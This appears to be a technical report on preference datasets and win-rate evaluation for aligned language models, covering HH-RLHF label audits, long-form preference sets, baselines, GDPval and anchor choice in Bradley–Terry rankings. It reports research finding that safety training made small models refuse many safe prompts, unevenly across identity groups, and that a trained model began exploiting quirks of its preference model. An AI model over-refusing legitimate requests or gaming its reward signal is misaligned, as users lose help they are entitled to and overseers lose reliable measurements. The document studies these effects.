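### An audit of the "chosen" responses

Many researchers treat a chosen response as an example of good behaviour. Chehbouni and colleagues tested that assumption on the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF by manually sorting a random tenth of its roughly 42,000 chosen conversations.

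| Category | Share | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 11.8% | Refused for safety reasons, or explained why the subject was harmful |
| Unhelpful | 44.5% | Avoided harm only by failing, for example by misunderstanding the question or writing nonsense |
| Harmful | 43.7% | Helped with the harmful request or expressed a harmful opinion |

When both responses in a pair were harmful, a worker who correctly identified the worse one left the other harmful response to be listed as chosen. The 43.7% is therefore not a rate of mislabelling. The 63% agreement between researchers and workers is better evidence of wrong labels.

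Only one person sorted most of the conversations. When two people sorted the same 400, their agreement was moderate (kappa = 0.50), but their totals were close (162 and 170 harmful, for instance), so the overall shares are more reliable than any single judgment. Chehbouni and colleagues also report that 45% of the preferred responses in BeaverTails were harmful, so the problem isn't confined to HH-RLHF.

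The audit also found that some prompts ask for help with violent crimes, while others are harmless, such as a question about what noises dinosaurs made. HH-RLHF has no severity labels, so a harmlessness win rate gives both kinds of prompt the same weight.

To find out what models learn from the data, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three small, older models on it with DPO. The models then refused between 44% and 63% of unsafe prompts in a separate test, but also between 16% and 34% of safe ones. Models trained on the helpfulness half alone refused almost nothing. Some of the new refusals were apologies for not understanding a clear question. The test detected refusals by searching for set phrases such as "I'm sorry", so a confused model could be scored as safe.

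Refusals also varied with the group a prompt mentioned. One model refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans but 20% of those that mentioned older people. When the researchers removed training examples whose prompts contained such identity terms, refusals of safe prompts fell for two of the three models.

HH-RLHF can still be useful for training, which needs only relative labels, because a model can learn something from the better of two bad responses. An experiment by Ji and colleagues suggests that how annotators label the pairs matters more than which of the two datasets a developer uses. They trained Alpaca-7B in several ways and had GPT-4 compare the resulting models with the original.

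| Training data | Helpfulness win rate | Harmlessness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 64.9% | 66.2% |
| BeaverTails, one combined label | 65.1% | 68.6% |
| BeaverTails, separate labels | 85.6% | 82.6% |

With one combined label, BeaverTails did little better than HH-RLHF. It did much better with separate labels and a training method designed to use them.

### Four uses of one dataset

A preference set can serve an evaluation in four ways:

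- Developers train the model on its pairs.
- Evaluators use its prompts as test prompts.
- Evaluators use its responses, usually the chosen ones, as the baseline.
- Evaluators train a reward model on its labels and use it as the judge.

Each use is reasonable on its own, but using one dataset for all four makes the evaluation circular, because the model gets credit for reproducing the labels even when they are wrong.

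HH-RLHF workers often preferred responses with broken links. Suppose training on their labels teaches a model to put a broken link in 40% of its responses, and the responses are otherwise exactly as good as the baseline's. A person who clicks on the links would count those 40% as losses and the rest as ties, for a win rate of 30% if a tie counts as half a win. A reward model trained on the same labels might score the 40% as wins, for a win rate of 70%.

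Using these datasets for the test prompts or the baseline adds further problems. If the test prompts also appeared in training, the model may have learned the preferred response to each one. Held-out prompts avoid this but still come from the same workers, with the same habits and interests. If the baseline is the dataset's chosen response, the model only has to beat responses written by models from 2024 or earlier. The audit found that 88% of the chosen responses in the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF were either unhelpful or harmful.

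Bai and colleagues measured part of this effect. They split their data in half, trained a separate preference model on each half, and used one to train a language model. Up to about 150,000 training samples, both preference models gave the language model similar scores. After that, the one used to train the language model scored it higher than the other did, which suggests the language model had begun to exploit quirks of that preference model. This check can't detect errors common to both halves, such as a preference for responses with broken links.

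Published work often combines at least two of the uses. Ji and colleagues trained a model against reward models built from BeaverTails, then used the same reward models to show that it had improved. The GPT-4 comparisons in the table above are stronger evidence because GPT-4 had no part in the labelling. In *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs* (September 2026), Campbell, Abbas and colleagues trained and tested a system for correcting harmful responses on separate portions of BeaverTails and of SafeRLHF, a related dataset. They used the safe responses already in the data as example corrections.

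*Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) deliberately used a circular evaluation. It relabeled 10,000 examples with reward models trained on all of BeaverTails, then used the same reward models to evaluate models trained on the new labels. This fairly tests whether a training algorithm optimizes the preferences it is given, but it provides no evidence that people would prefer the results. The paper also includes a separate evaluation with GPT as the judge.

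Testing on a different dataset from the one used for training may not remove the circularity, because many datasets share prompts. Most of the questions in BeaverTails come from Anthropic's red-team data, and the prompts in *Safe RLHF* (2023) come mainly from that data and BeaverTails. UltraFeedback and HelpSteer3 both draw on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share. Evaluators should search for duplicate prompts before training on one dataset and testing on another. Training and testing can also share a labeller. GPT-4 supplied the labels for UltraFeedback, so using it to judge a model trained on that dataset creates the same problem as in the example of the broken links, even without a reward model.

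An evaluator who can change only one of the four should usually change the judge. In the example, new prompts would leave the figure at 70%, while a judge who checked the links would lower it to 30%.

### What a high win rate on these prompts shows about long responses

An evaluator can still use the prompts in these sets to collect fairly long responses, since a current model might answer a cooking question from HH-RLHF in 600 tokens. If a reliable judge prefers these responses to another current model's responses of similar length, that is good evidence that the model is helpful on everyday questions. A win over the original 85-token response is much weaker evidence, because the judge may simply favour the longer text.

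For harmlessness, a high win rate mainly shows that a model responds well to short, openly hostile requests. The chosen responses in the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF average 39 tokens, or about 30 words, which is little more than a refusal. Qi and colleagues found that some safety training mostly affects the opening tokens of a response. A reward model trained on these pairs gets almost no training text from later in a response, so its score for the tenth page of a report is an extrapolation. The prompts also don't test whether a long report on a legitimate subject drifts into dangerous detail.

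The pairs also contain little evidence about organization, coverage or consistency between sections, because most of the responses have no sections. The PKU-SafeRLHF guidelines list as unsuitable for labelling creative writing that comes down to taste and questions that need expert knowledge of finance or physics, which are common subjects for long documents. The two sets with the longest average responses, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer3, have no harmlessness labels. Testing both helpfulness and harmlessness over a whole document requires preference data built from long responses, or new comparisons.

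A low win rate on these prompts is more informative than a high one. If a model often loses to a comparable model on one-line requests for dangerous help, its developers should fix that before they pay raters to read its 9,000-token reports.

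## Preference data built from long responses

Researchers have started to build preference datasets, such as OpenGenAlign, WritingPreferenceBench, LFQA-E and LongDPO, with longer text than the short exchanges in HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. Of these four, only WritingPreferenceBench and LongDPO contain many responses of a thousand words or more. None of the four has separate labels for harmlessness.

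### What changes with length

The most obvious change is the reading time. At 240 words a minute, an annotator would read two typical MT-Bench answers in just over a minute and two 7,000-word reports in almost an hour. If three people labeled each of 500 pairs, the reading would take about 30 hours in total for the short answers and nearly 1,500 hours for the reports.

Judging also takes longer than reading. *LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts needed around seven minutes to compare two answers of only a few paragraphs. Evaluators can save time by having people score each report once instead of comparing pairs, because scores for four reports on one prompt yield six comparisons. However, separate scores often produce ties. Chen and colleagues paid experts about $2,260 to assess 640 research reports this way, or roughly $3.50 per report.

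A single label is also less informative about a long document, which can be good in some parts and bad in others. Suppose report A is better than report B on nine topics out of ten, but A's section on the tenth recommends a dangerous dose of a drug. One annotator might prefer A for the nine sections, and another might prefer B because of the dose. The developer can't tell from either label which section needs fixing.

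Labels on long responses tend to confound content with length. In Long-form RewardBench, a test set for reward models, the preferred responses average 3,208 tokens and the rejected ones 2,741. Huang and colleagues argue that this isn't necessarily a bias, since a longer response often contains more useful information. Their argument is reasonable, but a reward model trained on such labels may learn to reward length itself. Liang, Li and colleagues give an example in *Self-Improvement of Open-Ended and Long-Form Responses via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, where the prompt asked for 66 words. A reward model trained on preference pairs gave a 688-word response 0.37 and a 58-word response 0.22. The human ratings were 1 for the long response and 4 for the short one.

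### Three sets that label whole responses

In *OpenGenAlign*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) built 33,000 training pairs, divided equally among three tasks: answering a question from retrieved web passages, describing a restaurant from its database entry, and summarizing a BBC article. For each prompt, they picked two of 12 models at random and collected a response from each.

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 then compared the two responses on hallucination (claims that the source material doesn't support), comprehensiveness and verbosity. For the web questions, it also considered whether each response cited its sources. The instructions gave most weight to hallucination and comprehensiveness. The researchers collected three verdicts on each pair and used the majority verdict as the label.

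Three annotators who had studied journalism checked the labels by comparing 100 pairs from each task. Their majority verdict matched o3's on 77% of the web questions, 83% of the restaurant descriptions and 82% of the summaries, an average of 81%. The margin of error on that average, which covers 300 pairs, is between four and five points. A reward model trained on the data matched o3's labels on 85.9% of held-out pairs, but it would match the human verdict on only about 72% if its mistakes were unrelated to o3's.

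In OpenGenAlign, "long-context" refers to the model's input. The answers to the web questions are only a few sentences long, and the judge penalizes verbosity. The set is useful for testing whether a response stays faithful to its sources, but of little use for evaluating the quality of a long report.

WritingPreferenceBench has longer responses. Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) designed it in *Beyond Correctness* so that creativity, style and emotional effect would decide the preference in each pair instead of correctness. Two creative-writing instructors drafted short briefs in 51 categories, from poems to product manuals. Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded the briefs into full prompts, which the instructors reviewed and revised. Twenty models then wrote five responses to each prompt, and an automatic filter removed about 15% of the responses for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or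 clear failures to follow the prompt.

Eleven annotators with eight hours of training scored the remaining responses from 0 to 3, where 1 meant formulaic, 2 competent and 3 creative. A pair was included only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better response, the scores differed by at least one point, and the pair passed a check for other differences, such as a large gap in length. The final set has 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese pairs.

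These controls only partly worked. Ying and colleagues describe the pairs as matched for length, but the preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. The medians are closer, at 962 and 792 words, so a minority of very long texts must account for much of the gap. Correctness may also decide some pairs. The rejected Chinese texts have a median score of 1, and the scoring guide lists awkward wording and writing in the wrong language as possible reasons for that score.

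Fan and colleagues, by contrast, made correctness the main criterion in LFQA-E. They took English questions from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five, using the top-ranked answer as a reference, and Chinese questions from exam papers that came with expert answers. Two annotators checked each reference, and the researchers discarded it if either found it inadequate. The responses to compare were human answers with similar votes or marks, and answers from two models of similar ability.

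Annotators with relevant training listed the key points in the reference and looked for them in both responses. They then chose the more complete response or declared a tie. Two people labelled each of the 7,323 comparisons, with substantial agreement (kappa of about 0.65). Length predicts these labels poorly. Always choosing the longer response matched 42.8% of the English labels and 52.6% of the Chinese ones, although some of the misses were ties, which this rule can't predict. Three people with doctorates who repeated the task matched 83.3% of the English labels and 76.5% of the Chinese ones.

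The limitation is again length. Fan and colleagues report average response lengths of 245 in English and 308 in Chinese, which is a few paragraphs at most, whether they counted words or tokens. Reference answers are also harder to use for larger tasks, because two good reports on a broad subject may make different points. For a 7,000-word report, a list of essential points is more practical than a single model answer.

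### Preferences between passages

Ping and colleagues argue that one verdict on a long response gives a model too little information about what to improve. Their method, LongDPO, therefore collects preferences between passages. They started with 2,500 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and used a tree search to build each response:

1. The model in training writes four versions of the next passage, each up to 2,048 tokens long.
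2. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, scores each version from 1 to 5 on seven principles, including accuracy, safety and reading experience, and the search uses the average.
3. The larger model checks versions against a memory of facts from earlier passages and rules out any that contradict it.
4. The consistent version with the highest average becomes the chosen passage, and another version, picked at random, becomes the rejected one.
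5. The search adds facts from the selected passage to the memory and continues from there, up to four passages deep.

The search ranks passages for further exploration by

priority = v + α √(2 ln(N / (1 + n)))

where v is the passage's average score, n is the number of times the search has visited it, N is the number of visits to the passage before it, and α sets the weight of the second term. Passages with few visits get a bonus, so the search doesn't simply follow whichever opening scored best.

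For the consistency check, the program cuts each candidate into 128-word pieces and finds the pieces that closely resemble a stored fact. The larger model then checks for contradictions. It also does not store facts that conflict with its own knowledge. This keeps a response internally consistent, but the larger model's own factual errors can still enter the memory.

If the chosen passage averages 2.5 or less, the larger model compares it with a version that did better on one of the principles and suggests improvements. The model in training then rewrites the passage. Training uses DPO on each pair of passages, with the loss

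−log σ(β [log(π(w) / π₀(w)) − log(π(l) / π₀(l))])

π(w) and π(l) are the probabilities that the model gives to the chosen and rejected passages after the prompt and all earlier passages. π₀ is the same probability under the starting model, σ is the logistic function, and β controls how far training can move the model. Ordinary DPO uses the same formula with complete responses instead of passages.

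Ping and colleagues tested both versions on LongBench-Write. The table gives the scores on requests for 4,000 words or more.

| Training | Llama: length | Llama: quality | Qwen: length | Qwen: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8 | 79.2 | 58.7 | 78.1 |
| Whole-response DPO | 81.1 | 80.9 | 60.9 | 78.8 |
| Passage-level, no rewriting | 83.9 | 79.5 | 64.0 | 80.2 |
| Passage-level, with rewriting | 88.3 | 85.1 | 71.1 | 85.4 |

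Passage labels alone raised the length scores by about three points over whole-response DPO, while quality fell by 1.4 points for Llama and rose by 1.4 for Qwen. Most of the improvement came from rewriting weak passages, but this result depends on the rewriting threshold. With a threshold of 2.0 or 3.0 instead of 2.5, Llama's quality score was 80.2 or 80.6, slightly below the 80.9 for whole-response DPO.

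Three students also compared responses from the LongDPO models with responses from the same models before this training.

| Criterion | Wins | Ties | Losses | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity | 65.0% | 8.3% | 26.7% | 69% |
| Consistency | 61.7% | 16.7% | 21.6% | 70% |
| Informativeness | 61.7% | 6.7% | 31.6% | 65% |

The percentages are consistent with a sample of about 60 comparisons, which would give a margin of error of roughly 12 points. The students agreed with one another between 58% and 65% of the time, while people choosing at random in these proportions would agree about 48% of the time. The results are fair evidence that the training helped, but they don't show that passage labels are better than whole-response labels, because the students didn't compare LongDPO with ordinary DPO.

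### What each kind of label gains and loses

A passage label shows where a response went wrong, and the labeller compares two continuations of the same text instead of two complete documents. But someone judging the second passage can't know whether the fourth will repeat it or whether the finished report will omit an important topic. The report can also be badly organized even if each passage is good.

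Passage labels also can't be used to compute a win rate for two models that write independently, because their reports don't share an opening and often don't have matching sections. Even when the sections match, averaging the verdicts can mislead. The report with the dangerous dose would win 90% of its sections, although it should lose on harmlessness. An evaluator therefore needs whole-response labels for the win rate, but can ask annotators to mark the passages that decided their verdicts. This keeps much of the diagnostic value of passage labels for little extra work.

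The choice between human and model labels depends partly on scale. At seven minutes per comparison, labelling LFQA-E twice took roughly 1,700 hours. At the same pace, people would have needed more than 11,000 hours to give the three verdicts on each of OpenGenAlign's training pairs. Using a model makes labelling such a set practical, but asking it three times doesn't remove its systematic errors.

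Model labels can also make an evaluation circular, as with GPT-4 and UltraFeedback. Zhang and colleagues trained a Llama model with their own reward model, and o3 preferred its responses to the original model's on 87.7% of prompts, compared with 71.9% after training with an existing reward model. Since o3 had labelled the new reward model's training data, some of the difference may reflect o3's particular preferences. Chen and colleagues raise the same concern about Long-form RewardBench, where models produced most of the labels.

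Human labels avoid this problem but can be noisy, as the students' modest agreement shows. The experts in LFQA-E had a reference answer, a clear criterion and much shorter texts. Model labels are therefore better for training, where volume matters, and human labels are better for a smaller test set.

| Set | Labelled data | Labeller | Response length | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenGenAlign | 33,000 training pairs | o3 | A few sentences for web questions | Testing faithfulness to sources |
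| WritingPreferenceBench | 1,800 pairs | Trained annotators | 1,450 words chosen, 840 rejected (English averages) | Testing creative writing |
| LFQA-E | 7,323 comparisons | Annotators with reference answers | A few paragraphs | Testing coverage of key points |
| LongDPO | Passage pairs from 2,500 instructions | Llama-3.1-70B | Up to 2,048 tokens per passage | Training long-form writers |

### Harmlessness labels on long responses

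Of the four, LongDPO comes closest to having a harmlessness label, because one of its seven principles is that the response is "non-toxic and safe". But the search averages the safety score with the other six. A passage that scores 1 for safety and 5 for everything else averages 4.4, so it would rank above a safe passage that scores 4 on every principle.

Other safety benchmarks tend to have long inputs or short responses. *LongSafety* (2025) pairs long documents with unsafe instructions, such as a request for fake news about a virus. *LongRM* (2025) tests reward models on responses to questions about long contexts. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) compares the severity of harm in prompts and responses, but half of its responses have 221 tokens or fewer.

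Long-form RewardBench includes harmlessness labels on responses of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. Huang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 answer 100 instructions at eight different lengths. For every 1,000 tokens, they inserted a ready-made harmful phrase into one copy of the response and a similar harmless phrase at the same place in the other. The labels are reliable because the researchers know which copy contains the harmful phrases. This is a good way to test whether a judge detects harmful phrases in a long response, but it doesn't show how often models generate harmful passages themselves, or whether a judge would detect dangerous advice that fits its context.

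There appears to be no public set of naturally written long responses that people have labelled for harmlessness. Evaluators who want to measure harmlessness over whole documents will have to collect those labels themselves.

### Choosing or building a test set

1. Match the task and the length to the intended use. Start with a sample of the requests that users make, and have the model answer a few dozen before paying for any labels. If the responses are 5,000-word reports, results on LFQA-E's short answers are weak evidence about them. An existing set is worth using only if both its prompts and its response lengths are close to the real ones.

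2. Keep the test prompts out of training, including near-copies. LongDPO and the chat section of Long-form RewardBench both take prompts from WildChat, so training on one and testing on the other could reuse some of them. Fan and colleagues reduced this risk by using exam papers that had not been online and forum questions from the previous six months. Now that LFQA-E is public, newer models may have trained on it, so an evaluator should write some new prompts for each major test.

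3. Include both ordinary and risky requests. A set of 400 prompts might contain 200 ordinary requests, 100 on legitimate but sensitive subjects such as pesticide regulation, and 100 that openly ask for harmful help. Report the three groups separately, and check the ordinary responses for harm too. In one case from *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, a neutral one-sentence statement with a severity of 0 led to a response with a severity of 2 for violence. Rare problems need large samples. If 1% of ordinary reports contain a harmful passage, there is still a 13% chance that a sample of 200 contains none.

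4. Have people label a random subset. Ask about helpfulness and harmlessness separately, allow ties, and have annotators mark the passages that decided each verdict. Give them practice pairs first. Fan and colleagues let annotators begin only after they reached 90% consistency on a trial set of 35. If people and the automatic judge agree on about 80% of pairs, a subset of 100 measures that agreement to within about eight points, and the evaluator can later use the same labels to correct the judge's score. With 7,000-word reports and two annotators per pair, those 100 pairs take nearly 200 hours to read, so the budget for human labels should be settled before the number of prompts.

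## Choosing the baseline and generating the responses

A win rate compares a model with a baseline, so the baseline determines what the result means. Evaluators commonly use five kinds.

| Baseline | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The same model before alignment training | Did the training help? | A poor starting model is easy to beat |
| A rival method on the same model | Is this method better than the alternative? | The rival may be badly tuned |
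| The dataset's preferred response | Does the model beat the stored text? | The text may be short, old or poor |
| A fixed strong model | Where does the model stand among many? | The strong model may win nearly every comparison |
| A human professional's work | Can the model match a skilled person? | Collecting and judging the work is expensive |

Using the model before training as the baseline gives the cleanest estimate of the training's effect, because the two models otherwise share the same knowledge and abilities. But this baseline can be very easy to beat, particularly on harmlessness. A model without safety training may answer almost any request, so the trained version could win 95% of comparisons and still be less safe than its competitors. A developer deciding whether to release an update learns more from comparing it with the previous release.

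Comparing a new method with other methods on the same model helps show where an improvement comes from. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding*, tested a method that steers a model towards a written principle as it generates each token. Their baselines included the plain model, the same model with the principle added to its prompt, and versions trained with reinforcement learning or DPO. The prompted model is the most important baseline here because, if the new method beat only the plain model, the whole gain might come from telling the model the principle, which needs no new method.

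Using the dataset's preferred response as the baseline requires no generation, but it can make the evaluation circular if the model was trained on the same data. In most datasets, the preferred response is also too short for a useful comparison with a long report.

### A professional's work as the baseline

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of models against human professionals. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine sectors of the US economy. Experts with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and supplied the finished product for each, such as a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. A task takes a professional seven hours on average.

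For a public subset of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the model's work with the professional's without knowing which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour. Two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, and an automatic grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time. The blinding was imperfect because Claude models often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally named itself.

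Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the original study, matching or beating the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. GPT-5.2 reached 70.9% in December 2025, according to Fortune (2025). In April 2026 OpenAI listed GPT-5.5 at 84.9%, GPT-5.4 at 83.0%, Claude Opus 4.7 at 80.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 67.3%. These appear to be the latest published scores against professionals. OpenAI gave no GDPval result for its later GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes (2026).

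All these figures count a tie as a full win. GPT-5.5's score means the professional's work won 15.1% of comparisons. If another 10% were ties, counting each tie as half a win would give GPT-5.5 a win rate of 79.9%. Epoch AI, a research organization that republishes the results, shows wins alone by default and reports wins plus ties separately.

GDPval tasks come with full instructions and allow no follow-up questions, so the scores cover only part of a professional's job. OpenAI's economists compared one model's gains on GDPval with the growth in businesses' use of frontier models. The correlation across 19 kinds of department was 0.34, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). With only 19 data points, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance, so it is weak evidence that GDPval scores predict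 how people use the models.

### Bradley–Terry and Elo scores

Evaluators with many models to rank often compare each of them with a single anchor and then infer how they would do against one another. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a score s and predicts that model i beats model j with probability

P(i beats j) = e^s(i) / (e^s(i) + e^s(j))

A computer finds the scores that make the observed verdicts most probable. In this model, the odds that B beats A are B's odds of beating the anchor divided by A's odds of beating it. If A beats the anchor 60% of the time, its odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. If B beats the anchor 70% of the time, its odds are 70 to 30, or 2.33. The predicted odds that B beats A are then 2.33 / 1.5 = 1.56, a win rate of about 61%.

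Elo scores, which come from chess, express the same relationship on a different scale:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is i's score minus j's. A lead of 100 points predicts a 64% win rate and a lead of 400 points predicts 91%. In the example, A is 70 points above the anchor and B is 147 points above it, and the gap of 77 points again gives 61%.

The original Elo system updates both players' ratings after every game, so the final ratings depend on the order of the games. This makes them noisy for ranking language models, as Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues note in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026). Many leaderboards now fit a Bradley–Terry model to all the verdicts at once and still call the result "Elo".

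Only differences between scores are meaningful, so someone has to fix one model's score. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, runs GDPval's tasks as GDPval-AA v2.1 and sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. The models face many different opponents, mostly ones with similar ratings, so DeepSeek V4.1 Flash isn't an anchor in the sense used here. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* with 1866, which corresponds to a predicted win rate of 82% against DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Another of the company's tests, AA-Briefcase, sets GPT-5.5 at 1000 instead, so scores from the two tests can't be compared directly.

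When every model has been compared only with the same anchor, Bradley–Terry scores contain no information beyond the win rates. They rank the models in the same order and add a prediction about pairs that nobody has compared.

### When preferences are not transitive

That prediction assumes that preferences are transitive, meaning that if A beats the anchor and the anchor beats B, then A beats B. Don-Yehiya and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Xu, Ruis and colleagues, *Investigating non-transitivity in LLM-as-a-judge*, which found that language-model judges' preferences aren't always transitive and that this made rankings depend on the choice of anchor.

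A judge can produce a cycle without being careless. Consider three reports on the same subject:

| Report | Accuracy | Coverage | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best | Middle | Worst |
| B | Worst | Best | Middle |
| Anchor | Middle | Worst | Best |

A judge that picks whichever report is better on two of the three qualities will prefer A to the anchor, the anchor to B, and B to A. Comparing A and B only with the anchor would rank A above B, even though the judge prefers B to A. Cycles like this may be more common with long responses than with short ones, because a judge has more qualities to weigh.

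The inference can also fail when the judge is perfectly consistent on every prompt. With the same win rates of 60% and 70% on 100 prompts, both models might beat the anchor on the same 60 prompts, B alone on another 10, and neither on the remaining 30. The verdicts then separate A from B on only 10 prompts. If A were slightly better than B on each of the other 90, it would win 90% of direct comparisons instead of the predicted 39%. Real models are unlikely to differ so neatly, but the two win rates don't rule it out.

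Don-Yehiya and colleagues accept that judges violate transitivity on single prompts but expect the violations to matter less over hundreds of prompts. Averaging removes random cycles but not those that come from a stable difference between models, such as one model always being more accurate and another always being clearer.

For the same reasons, readers can't compare win rates measured against different baselines. GPT-4, for example, scored 95.3% and 23.6% on the two versions of AlpacaEval. If one paper reports a win rate of 80% over an untrained base model and another reports 65% over a strong commercial model, the second result may well be more impressive. If the commercial model beats the base model 90% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that the second paper's model would beat the base model 94% of the time. But this calculation requires the win rate between the two baselines,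 which papers rarely report. It also assumes that preferences are transitive and that all the win rates come from the same judge and prompts.

GDPval can be used to roughly check how well such predictions work. An earlier version of Artificial Analysis' scale put professionals' work at about 1000, according to *GDPval-AA v2*, an online reference page from systems-analysis.ru. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) lists several models' scores on that version. The usual Elo formula can convert these scores into predicted win rates over professionals.

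| Model | GDPval-AA v2 score | Predicted win rate over professionals | GDPval, wins or ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1,493.7 | 94% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 962.3 | 45% | 67.3% |

The prediction is too high for GPT-5.5. It is too low for Gemini unless about 45% of Gemini's comparisons with professionals were ties. Non-transitivity may not be the cause, because Artificial Analysis uses language models as judges and gives the models it tests its own set of tools. Whatever the cause, a score on this scale is a poor substitute for a direct comparison with professionals.

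### Which model makes a good anchor

Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured how much the choice of anchor affects a ranking. They used 22 models and the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0, of which 500 are difficult questions on subjects such as programming and mathematics and 250 ask for creative writing. Five language models each judged every pair of models on every prompt, making 866,250 comparisons in all. For each judge, the researchers ranked the models using all of its comparisons. They then ranked the models again using only the comparisons with one anchor, and repeated this with each of the 22 models as the anchor.

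They measured the match between two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best anchor was Gemma 3 27B, with a τ of 0.957, and the worst was o3, with 0.818. The 22 models form 231 pairs, so the ranking with Gemma as the anchor reversed 5 pairs and the ranking with o3 reversed 21.

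OpenAI's o3 was also the strongest model in the set. τ was highest for anchors ranked in the middle and lowest for those at either end. The evidence is firmer for strong anchors than for weak ones. o3 was the worst anchor for all five judges, whether the researchers compared the results with the judge's full ranking or with human votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models. Llama 4 Maverick, which DeepSeek-V3 ranked near the bottom, was a poor anchor for three judges but better than average for the other two. Falcon 40B, the weakest of 11 models on AlpacaEval's prompts, had a τ of only 0.600.

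The choice of anchor mattered at least as much as the choice of judge. When every pair was used, the best and worst judges differed by 0.18 in their correlation with the human ranking. For a single judge, the correlation differed by between 0.18 and 0.31 from the best anchor to the worst.

Extreme anchors work badly because many models get the same verdict against them. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model. If the judge reported only wins and losses, those prompts would provide no information about how the other 21 models rank. If k of the 21 models beat the anchor on a prompt, the verdicts separate k × (21 − k) of the 210 pairs of models. That is 110 pairs, or 52%, when 10 models win, but only 38 pairs, or 18%, when 2 do.

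Don-Yehiya and colleagues define an anchor's informativeness as the share of cases, across all prompts and pairs of models, in which the two models receive different verdicts against the anchor on the same prompt. It was 45% for o3 and 61% for o3 Mini, the highest in the set. Both figures can exceed what wins and losses alone would allow because the judges used a five-point scale, which distinguishes a slight loss from a clear one. Informativeness accounted for about 59% of the variation in τ between anchors.

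### How many prompts an anchor needs

Uninformative comparisons raise the number of prompts that an evaluation needs. The researchers calculated this for a sign test, which looks only at the prompts where two models' verdicts differ and asks whether one model has the better verdict on more than half of them. If the true share is p, the number of informative prompts required is approximately

n = [(0.5 × 1.645 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

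The constants 1.645 and 0.842 correspond to a one-sided test with a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For p = 0.55, the formula gives 617, which is divided by the anchor's informativeness to get the total number of prompts.

| Better model's share of informative prompts | Informative prompts needed | Total with o3 Mini (61%) | Total with o3 (45%) |
|---|---|---|---|
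| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |
| 70% | 37 | 61 | 83 |

Arena-Hard has 750 prompts and AlpacaEval has 805, too few to detect a 55% edge reliably, even with the best anchor. A 55% edge means that one model gets the better verdict on 55% of the prompts where the two models' verdicts differ, not that it beats the anchor 55% of the time. With o3 Mini as the anchor, one model does better on about 34% of all prompts, the other does better on 27%, and they tie on 39%.

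A test that uses the size of each difference as well as its direction needs fewer prompts. In a simulation where 54% of comparisons were informative, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test needed 930 prompts, compared with 1,143 for the sign test. Adding prompts helps with most anchors but doesn't make up for a bad one. As the set grew to about 600 prompts, the average anchor's ranking came to match human votes about as well as the full ranking did, while the ranking with o3 as the anchor remained far behind.

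These numbers strongly favor comparing two models directly when responses are long. With o3 Mini as the anchor, detecting a 55% edge takes 1,012 prompts and 2,024 verdicts, because the judge compares each model with the anchor. If the edge were the same head to head, 617 untied verdicts would be enough. When an expert needs an hour for each comparison, as in GDPval, the direct comparison saves about 1,400 hours.

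### When to use an anchor

Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise against using an anchor unless the evaluation needs one. Many evaluations have a natural baseline, such as the existing training method that a new one is meant to improve on. The evaluator should then compare the two directly and draw no conclusions about other pairs. Tests of alignment training usually have a natural baseline, such as the untrained model or the previous release, and the finding about mid-ranked anchors is no reason to replace it with an unrelated model of middling quality.

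With two or three models and no natural baseline, the evaluator can compare every pair. Three models require three comparisons per prompt, the same number as comparing each model with an outside anchor. With four or more, running only the few comparisons that matter may be enough, for example between a new method, a version of it that uses less compute, and the standard alternative.

A leaderboard that ranks many models needs an anchor, or at least another way to avoid comparing every pair. The best anchor ranks near the middle of the set, so a leaderboard of very strong models needs a strong anchor, and an anchor that suits this year's models will probably be too weak for next year's. A small trial can identify a bad choice in advance. The researchers estimated informativeness using just 10 prompts and three models, and their estimates had a correlation of more than 0.86 with the values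 from the full data. They recommend publishing the anchor's informativeness with the ranking.

The same reasoning applies to human baselines. A professional's work was a good baseline in 2025, when the best model matched or beat it about half the time. Now that several models do so more than 80% of the time, a professional baseline separates the leading models less well, but it is still the right one for testing whether a model can match a professional. Patwardhan and colleagues anticipated this and suggested replacing the human baseline with increasingly strong models.

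The study is a limited guide to long-form evaluation because all five judges were open-weight models and the prompts weren't chosen to elicit reports of several thousand words. If judges declare more ties on long documents, anchors will be less informative than they were in the study.

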